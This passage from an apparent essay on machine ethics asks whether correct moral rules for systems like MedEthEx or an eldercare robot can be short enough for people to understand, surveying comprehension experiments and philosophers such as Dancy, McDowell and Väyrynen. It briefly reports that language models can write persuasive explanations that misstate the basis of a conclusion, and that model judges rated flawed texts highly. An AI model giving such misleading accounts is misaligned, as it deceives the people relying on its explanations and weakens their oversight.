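Lage and colleagues' participants could look at the rule while they answered, whereas the players had to learn a strategy and use it from memory. This may explain why Lage's participants handled ten lines without a significant loss of accuracy, despite the apparent limit of two to four clauses. A hospital committee with the rule on the table is more like Lage's participants, while a carer who has read a robot's rules once and must predict what it will do is more like the players. Both could probably manage MedEthEx's two clauses for challenging a refusal, but the ten clauses of the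 eldercare robot's rule would be too much for the carer to remember.

Teaching a rule in stages may help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) keeps both limits of the cognitive window but gives explanations in sequence. This helped people rediscover merge sort, a standard method for sorting lists. A hospital could teach the clause about harm before the one about great benefits.

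Explanations can also be inaccurate. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the highlighting overlapped with the part of the graph that mattered by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some inaccuracy in an explanation may therefore do little harm to understanding, though overlap in highlighting is not the same as the fidelity of a simplified moral rule. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance.

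### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier experiments, researchers used hand-made templates or adjusted the wording themselves. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work. An inductive logic programming system learned to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, which is the test that splits the possible fault locations most evenly. Language models then turned the learned program into plain English, and other models rated the results.

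The researchers compared 40 people who practised without explanations, 62 who read the models' explanations and 42 who read short ones by experts. All chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

Among the 56 participants who had done well on their first attempt, those who read the experts' short explanations did better on circuits than those who read the models' explanations or none. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. The experts had written only a few sentences about the central rule, while the models' texts were longer and more elaborate. Ai and colleagues suspect that reading the longer texts took more effort than the task was worth.

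The models acting as judges missed this problem. They rated the generated texts above hand-made templates that had helped people in earlier experiments. For one of the three lessons, some of the highest-rated texts contained a serious error, which the researchers had to catch by hand. Newer models could probably write shorter and more accurate explanations, but a hospital still shouldn't assume that staff will understand a summary just because a language model rated it highly.

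*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* adds that language models can write persuasive explanations that misstate the basis of a conclusion. When Kleijwegt and colleagues' experts repaired inconsistent rules with a model's help, they had some protection against this because a separate program had found the inconsistencies and could check the repairs. A person who reads a model's summary of a whole moral rule has no such protection unless someone compares the summary with the formal rule.

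### Rules that sound convincing

A rule can be persuasive without being easy to apply. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a rule more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it, more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. The rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered days is comprehensible but not justifiable.

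Many learning programs are designed to favor short rules, partly because their designers assume people prefer them. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this assumption with pairs of machine-learned rules about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule, usually covering about the same number of cases. Across all the experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments, mostly about which rule in a pair was more plausible. They showed no general preference for shorter rules, and on two of the four topics they slightly preferred longer ones.

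One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed description more likely than a less detailed one that includes it. Adding a condition to a clause makes it apply to fewer cases, but may also make it sound better supported. For example, a clause might have a hospital challenge a refusal if the patient faces severe harm, seems frightened and has a worried family. This clause sounds more considered than one that mentions only severe harm, but it excludes frightened patients in the same danger who have no family.

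A short rule can still be hard to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeat a joke by Munroe about directions to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. These directions may be the most compact way to describe a route, but no driver would want them.

The participants in these experiments didn't have to apply the rules, and the researchers deliberately chose topics on which participants couldn't easily check them. Committee members who read a moral rule once and vote on it are in much the same position. Their approval shows that they find the rule plausible, but not that they could predict the decisions it will lead to.

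### From applying a moral rule to judging it

Krarup and colleagues' study of robot ethics did use moral decisions, but its participants read an explanation of one verdict rather than a whole rule. In most of the other experiments, people had no reason to care what the rule required. This made their understanding easier to measure, because they had no prior views on questions such as what an alien should eat.

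People have views about patients who refuse treatment, so someone who shares the values behind MedEthEx might predict most of its verdicts without reading the rule. A high score would not prove that they had understood it. A fair test would have to include cases where the rule differs from common opinion. The SLEEC rule about a person on the floor would be a good choice, because its original version stopped the robot from calling for help when the person was unconscious. A participant who relied on common sense would get that case wrong.

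Readers of a moral rule must also decide whether it is right, which means thinking of a case, working out the rule's verdict, reaching their own and comparing the two. Applying the rule is only one of these steps, so a rule that people can apply may still be too complicated for them to judge. For example, a person could correctly predict all 32 verdicts of the invented hospital rule and still approve it.

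The question most likely to reveal that rule's fault is what would happen to a certain patient if he didn't understand his illness. Lage and colleagues' participants had the most trouble with questions of this kind, about how a change in the facts would affect the verdict. In the experiments on length, their odds of answering such questions correctly were about a fifth of their odds of predicting a verdict correctly.

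Researchers could measure this kind of moral judgement more directly by planting a fault in a rule and counting how many readers find it. None of these experiments did so with a moral rule. The fault would need to be one almost everybody recognises once they see it, like the one in the hospital rule. If ethicists disagreed about whether it was a fault, nobody could say which readers had judged the rule correctly.

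## Can correct moral rules be short?

A learning program can make a moral rule longer than necessary, for example by printing conditions that exclude nothing. But some of the length may be necessary. If the right decision in a hospital depends on many facts that affect one another, any rule short enough for a committee to follow will get some cases wrong, even if a better program produces it. Some philosophers argue that no rule of any length could be right.

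Ross accepted part of this view. Jonathan Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, distinguishes two ways to read a principle such as "don't break promises". As an absolute principle, it means that every act that breaks a promise is wrong, whatever else is true of the act. As a contributory principle, it means that breaking a promise counts against an act, which may still be right overall. Absolute principles can't conflict, because if one forbade an act that another required, one of them would be false. Ross's principles are contributory, so they can conflict. For example, if an unjust act would save Holland from flooding, the injustice counts against it and the rescue counts for it.

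Ross's list of duties is short, but it doesn't settle whether to save Holland. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he believed in principles about prima facie duties but not about what a person ought to do overall.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy doubts that a short set of rules can capture morality. He is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view, which generalists reject, that sound moral thinking doesn't depend on principles. His main argument is based on holism about reasons. A feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it.

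His first example is about perception rather than morality. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose a woman has taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. If something looks red to her, that is now a reason to believe it is blue. The red appearance no longer supports red at all, which is different from supporting it weakly and being outweighed by stronger evidence.

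Dancy thinks moral reasons work in the same way. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, which is normally a reason to do it, but it is no reason at all if he is sweating because he is torturing somebody. Nobody owes the torturer an apology for not wiping his brow, whereas in Ross's case of the promise and the accident, the promise still counts and the woman owes her friend something for breaking it.

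The rules that MedEthEx and GenEth learn can't represent such a change. Each condition sets a minimum for a duty differential, so a higher score on a duty can never stop an action from being preferable. If wiping the torturer's brow scores 1 for doing good, that point can only count in the action's favour. A programmer could score it 0 instead, but would then have to notice the torture and make the difficult judgement before the rule is applied.

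Rules with yes-or-no conditions are more flexible, since a clause can require that the man is not a torturer, but it is hard to know when to stop adding conditions. Dancy describes a generalist who tries to state exactly when a promise is a reason to act. A promise to do something immoral may not be such a reason, so the generalist adds "and the act is not immoral". A promise made under threat may not be one either, so the generalist adds another condition, and Dancy sees "no obvious stopping point" to these additions.

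Even a finished clause would blur a distinction that Dancy considers important. The promise counts in favour of the act, whereas the absence of a threat is only needed for the promise to count, so he calls it an enabling condition. Because a clause joins both conditions with "and", a template would produce "you should visit her because you promised and nobody threatened you", which makes the absence of a threat sound like a reason to visit.

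Holism also challenges the way these programs learn. MedEthEx used four judged cases to reach verdicts on 14 others by assuming that each duty always counts in the same direction. According to Dancy, a feature that mattered in one case may matter in the next, but the first case shows no more than that. He compares moral experience to knowing the word "and". A competent speaker understands "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without deriving either from one basic meaning.

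Some philosophers apply holism to only some reasons. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002) discusses a weaker particularism, on which certain considerations can count for an act in one case and against an act in another, while others always count the same way. Those constant considerations could form the core of a rule. For instance, cruelty might always count against an act, though Dancy thinks a cruel response may occasionally be what a situation calls for.

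The philosopher Selim Berker makes a different objection, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that particularists must deny that any finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to a verdict. But if nobody could state how reasons combine, it is hard to explain what "counting in favour" means. Ross's view faces a similar question, since he also thought that nobody could state how the duties add up.

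### Kindness and "Add 2"

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that nobody can codify what a good person knows. However carefully someone drew up the rules, cases would arise in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". This could happen even if the person had not changed their mind, because the rules never captured what they thought.

McDowell's main example is kindness, which seems to mean paying attention to other people's feelings. A programmer might try to write that as a separate rule, but sometimes one person's right matters more than another person's feelings. Suppose a son begs a nurse not to tell his mother how ill she is, and the mother asks. The truth will upset the son, but the mother has a right to it. A nurse who attended only to the son's feelings would do the wrong thing, and McDowell doesn't count a disposition that leads to wrong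 acts as the virtue of kindness. A kind person must therefore also recognise when rights matter more, or when courage, honesty or any other virtue does. On this view, a correct rule about kindness can't be short unless the rules for all of morality can be.

McDowell also rejects a ranking of concerns, even one with a different order for each type of situation. When a friend is in trouble on the night of a party, a good person sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters. Nobody can write down in advance which fact will matter in each situation.

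McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that judgement without a rule need not be arbitrary, though many people will feel that it is. A pupil who has been told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that this is doing the same as before. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000 fits both the normal rule and the strange one. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, going on correctly depends on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and that ethics can rely on such a sense too.

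This argument removes one reason for expecting a moral code to exist, but it doesn't prove that none exists. "Add 2" is a good rule of two words. McDowell's positive case is mostly that codification looks implausible to anyone without a prejudice in its favour. A generalist can reply that many natural phenomena also seemed too varied for laws until somebody found the laws.

For a machine with fixed inputs, a correct code must exist in one sense. If each of the 1,024 combinations of the eldercare robot's perceptions has a best action, a 1,024-line table of those actions is a complete rule. McDowell's point then applies to the choice of perceptions. A patient who refuses his medicine on the morning after his wife's death looks the same to the robot as one who refuses because he dislikes the taste. Even the best table has to treat them alike until someone adds a perception that distinguishes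 them.

### The pattern behind a moral word

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They begin with a judgement that changes twice. We learn that a man broke a promise and think he acted wrongly. When we learn that he had to break it to save a life, we decide he acted rightly. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgement.

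Dancy could welcome this example, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith think it shows how moral words depend on descriptive facts. People learn "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of cases and then apply the words to new cases. If right acts had nothing in common except that people call them right, this ability would be a mystery, so right acts must share some pattern.

A rule for their example is easy to state: breaking a promise is wrong unless it saves a life, and wrong even then if more lives are lost as a result. But another fact could change the verdict again, and the argument sets no limit on how many such facts there are. Most philosophers on both sides accept that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way. This guarantees a true rule of a kind, with one clause for every complete description of a situation in which an act is right. The rule would be in disjunctive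 normal form, like MedEthEx's, but nobody could write it down. Both sides also generally agree that it would not count as a principle, because it explains nothing.

The pattern that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need is more orderly than this, but people may not be able to state it either. Most English speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical even if they can't state the rule it breaks. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) resists the claim that a natural pattern must exist, and offers a limited defence of the view that right acts may have no natural feature in common. McDowell would reply that the pupil relies on a shared human nature. If we say instead that the pupil has found a hidden formula, we still have to explain how anyone could guess it from a few examples.

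Neural networks can help test part of this dispute because they can learn to sort cases without being given a principle. Guarini (2006) trained one on moral cases and concluded that some classification may be possible without consulting principles. But he thought principles better explained how people reclassify cases when they reconsider them. A network that sorted every case correctly would show that a pattern exists, but it would not give people a rule they could read.

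### Principles that allow for exceptions

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument but deny that it leads to particularism, because the way reasons change from case to case may itself follow a rule. For example, if pleasure is good unless it is malicious, then pleasure is a holistic reason, since it counts in some cases and not in others, yet the principle is only a few words long. Holism alone therefore doesn't determine whether correct moral rules are long or short.

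They suggest that there are a finite number of reasons, and a finite number of background facts that can switch each one on or off. The length of the resulting rule would depend on how regular the switching is. For example, five yes-or-no facts might affect each of Ross's seven duties. If each fact cancels the duty by itself, every duty needs one line with five exceptions, and the whole set fits on a page. If the facts interact, each duty may need a separate line for each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or 224 lines in total. Neither version covers how to balance the duties that still apply.

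McKeever and Ridge also argue that a wise person, who reliably judges new cases correctly, must have at least an implicit grasp of a full set of exceptionless principles. Critics reply that real people are less reliable than that, and that their moral skill may fail in circumstances unlike any they have met. Even if the argument works, people can't dictate a principle to a programmer if they grasp it only implicitly. They can state default principles, such as "a promise is a reason to act, other things being equal", but these leave out the exceptions.

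Richard Holton's proposal is shorter still. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. Programmers use something similar when they let "not" mean that the program can't prove a statement. But Holton's phrase refers to every true moral principle, whereas a program can check only the principles that someone has entered. If nobody entered an exception for lying to a murderer, the program will find that nothing overrides the rule and will tell the murderer the truth.

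### Why lying is wrong when it is

A hedged principle has its exceptions built in, usually as an "unless" clause. In *Moral Principles*, Knoks uses logic to model and compare hedged and ranked principles. In his example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner sees a child drowning in a pond on the way. The ranked version has one principle for keeping the promise and a stronger one for saving the child. Under the hedged version, the person should keep the promise unless a child needs help. Knoks proves that hedged principles can reproduce everything in his model of ranked ones.

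Rules with built-in exceptions, or hedged rules, may take more words than a ranking of duties. For each pair of rules that can conflict, Knoks requires at least one to include an exception for the other. If each of Ross's seven duties could conflict with every other, there would be 21 pairs and so at least 21 exceptions, while a simple ranking would take seven lines. An eighth duty would add one line to the ranking and seven exceptions to the hedged rules. Knoks doesn't think that helping always outweighs keeping a promise, so a realistic set would need finer distinctions. Hedging also loses part of Ross's view, because if a promise to a friend doesn't apply when a child is drowning, then under the rule there is no reason to make it up to the friend afterwards.

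Väyrynen (2009), in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, proposes a way to avoid listing the exceptions. Lying, when it is wrong, is wrong for some reason, and a lie is a permissible exception if that reason doesn't apply to it. He gives two toy examples of such a reason: lies damage the useful practice of trusting what people say, and the listener is owed the truth. The last row of the table gives another example.

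| Lie | If lying is wrong because it damages trust | If lying is wrong because the listener is owed the truth |
|---|---|---|
| to another player in Diplomacy, a board game that depends on deceit | acceptable, if it doesn't affect trust outside the game | acceptable, because the players agreed to it |
| to a government death squad looking for one's daughter | depends on the effect on trust | acceptable, because the squad has no right to know |
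| to a friend, who will never find out | little or nothing wrong with it | wrong, unless something else justifies it |

The principle is now short: lying is wrong except when the listener isn't owed the truth. A person can understand it without memorising any exceptions, and can apply it to a case nobody has thought of. This reply is the most promising for anyone who wants a rule that people can state and use.

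A short principle is less useful to a programmer. A robot cannot sense whether someone is owed the truth, so somebody must either judge this in each case or write a definition, which may be as long as the list that the principle replaced. The term "fully autonomous" shortens MedEthEx's rule, but it also requires judgment or a definition. People still disagree about which explanation is right. Two people could both accept "lying is wrong" and discover only in a later case that they had accepted different rules.

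### The children who ate the daisies

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, defend giving machines stated moral principles. They point out that anyone who can think "it is wrong for Jane to gratuitously lie to Mary" can also think "it is wrong for Mary to gratuitously lie to Jane", and they take this as a sign that moral reasoning uses general rules. They also cite studies in which professional ethicists' judgements about cases were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. This is a problem for particularists, who rely on people judging each case correctly and have no principle to check those judgements against.

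They add that particularists concede that people use rules in moral reasoning, and they say a theory based on rules doesn't have to treat every case alike. In their own proposal, a few general principles produce a factual test for each plan of action, and the machine may use learned data to find out whether the plan passes. The principles stay short because the facts about particular cases go into the tests. But their example about Jane depends heavily on the word "gratuitously", which excludes lies told for a good reason and leaves the reader to decide which reasons are good.

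In *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, Seo and Thorson illustrate the difficulty with a story by the playwright Jean Kerr. Before a dinner party, Kerr told her three young sons not to go into the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. They obeyed, but they ate the daisies on the dining table, which she had not thought to forbid.

A mother whose boys have eaten the daisies on her table could add a rule against it, but they might then eat the candles. The shorter rule "don't spoil anything" covers both, but only for a child who already knows what counts as spoiling a table. A rule needs further rules for applying it, and those need others. Badea and Artus call this the interpretation problem: a rule can always be read in ways its author didn't intend. Adding words rules out some of these readings, but the new words need interpretation too.

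The problem arises when a person turns a moral rule into a formula, since a computer can run the formula without having to understand it. Seo and Thorson think that any moral rule can in principle be put into a form that a computer can run, but this doesn't tell us whether a programmer has actually done so. Following Wittgenstein, they argue that whether someone is following a rule correctly depends on a community that can recognise mistakes. Diners, for example, agree on what counts as miscalculating a tip, but for many ethical rules there may be no community whose agreement would settle whether the rule has been followed correctly.

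### Rules that people have to learn

In all these arguments, the correct rule exists whether or not people can learn it. Rule consequentialists such as Brad Hooker (not the John Hooker who works with Kim on machine ethics) reject this. They hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the code whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Those consequences include the effort of teaching the code and the mistakes people make in applying it, so simplicity is part of what makes a moral rule correct.

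Suppose a long code would do 100 units of good if everyone followed it perfectly, and a short one would do 90. People misapply the long code 30% of the time and the short one 5% of the time, and a misapplied code does no good.

| | Long code | Short code |
|---|---|---|
| Followed by people | 70 | 85.5 |
| Followed without mistakes by a machine | 100 | 90 |

The short code is right for people, even though it gives worse answers in some cases, but the same reasoning favours the long code for a machine. A theory meant to explain why moral rules are simple could therefore imply that a hospital's staff and its software ought to follow different rules.

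Machines also have limits. Stenseke concludes that a computer would need an unmanageable amount of time to solve most of the problems that moral theories pose perfectly. It could easily store ten thousand exceptions to a rule, but would struggle to trace all the consequences of an action. Consequentialists already distinguish the standard that makes acts right from the guides people should use in practice. An investor's standard of success may be "buy low and sell high", but "hold a varied portfolio" is far better advice. A machine would need guides too, though they could be much longer than ours.

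Hooker also argues that cooperation depends on predicting what others will do, and that people with shared rules are easier to predict than people who judge every case afresh. Dancy replies that we often predict such judgements quite well. In other fields, much of the research comparing fixed rules with expert judgement favours the rules. However, those studies compare success at tasks such as clinical prediction, where later outcomes show who was right, and moral verdicts have no such outcomes. Hooker's argument also weakens as rules acquire exceptions and vague terms, because these make their results harder to foresee.

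### What a machine's rule owes to other people

A long moral code is hard for people to learn, but a machine can copy one in a second. Its behavior must still be predictable, because a carer has to know what a robot will do. A robot may follow a rule of ten thousand lines consistently and still surprise everyone who lives with it.

Stephen Darwall argues that people can hold one another accountable only if they can formulate moral principles publicly, and that moral obligation depends on this accountability. A machine may not be accountable to anyone, but the hospital that uses it is. If the hospital's software repeatedly challenges a patient's refusal of treatment, he can ask the hospital to justify this, but he cannot assess an answer that only cites a rule number.

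Particularists can accept that he is owed a reason but deny that the reason has to be a principle. The staff could tell him which facts of his case mattered, and he could dispute them. This may often be enough, and it doesn't require a short rule, since the reason for one verdict can be short even when the rule is very long.

Such an explanation works less well when the patient compares himself with someone else. Suppose the software rejects his refusal but accepts another patient's in what looks like the same situation, and the hospital explains that the first man was frightened. Any two patients differ in some way, so the hospital could always find a difference to mention, even if the software actually accepted the second refusal because that treatment would have lost money. Dancy recognises this danger of special pleading and recommends looking harder at the case. But the first man can't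 examine the other patient's case or the program. A public principle that fear weakens a refusal, whoever the patient is, would at least let him ask whether the other patient was frightened too.
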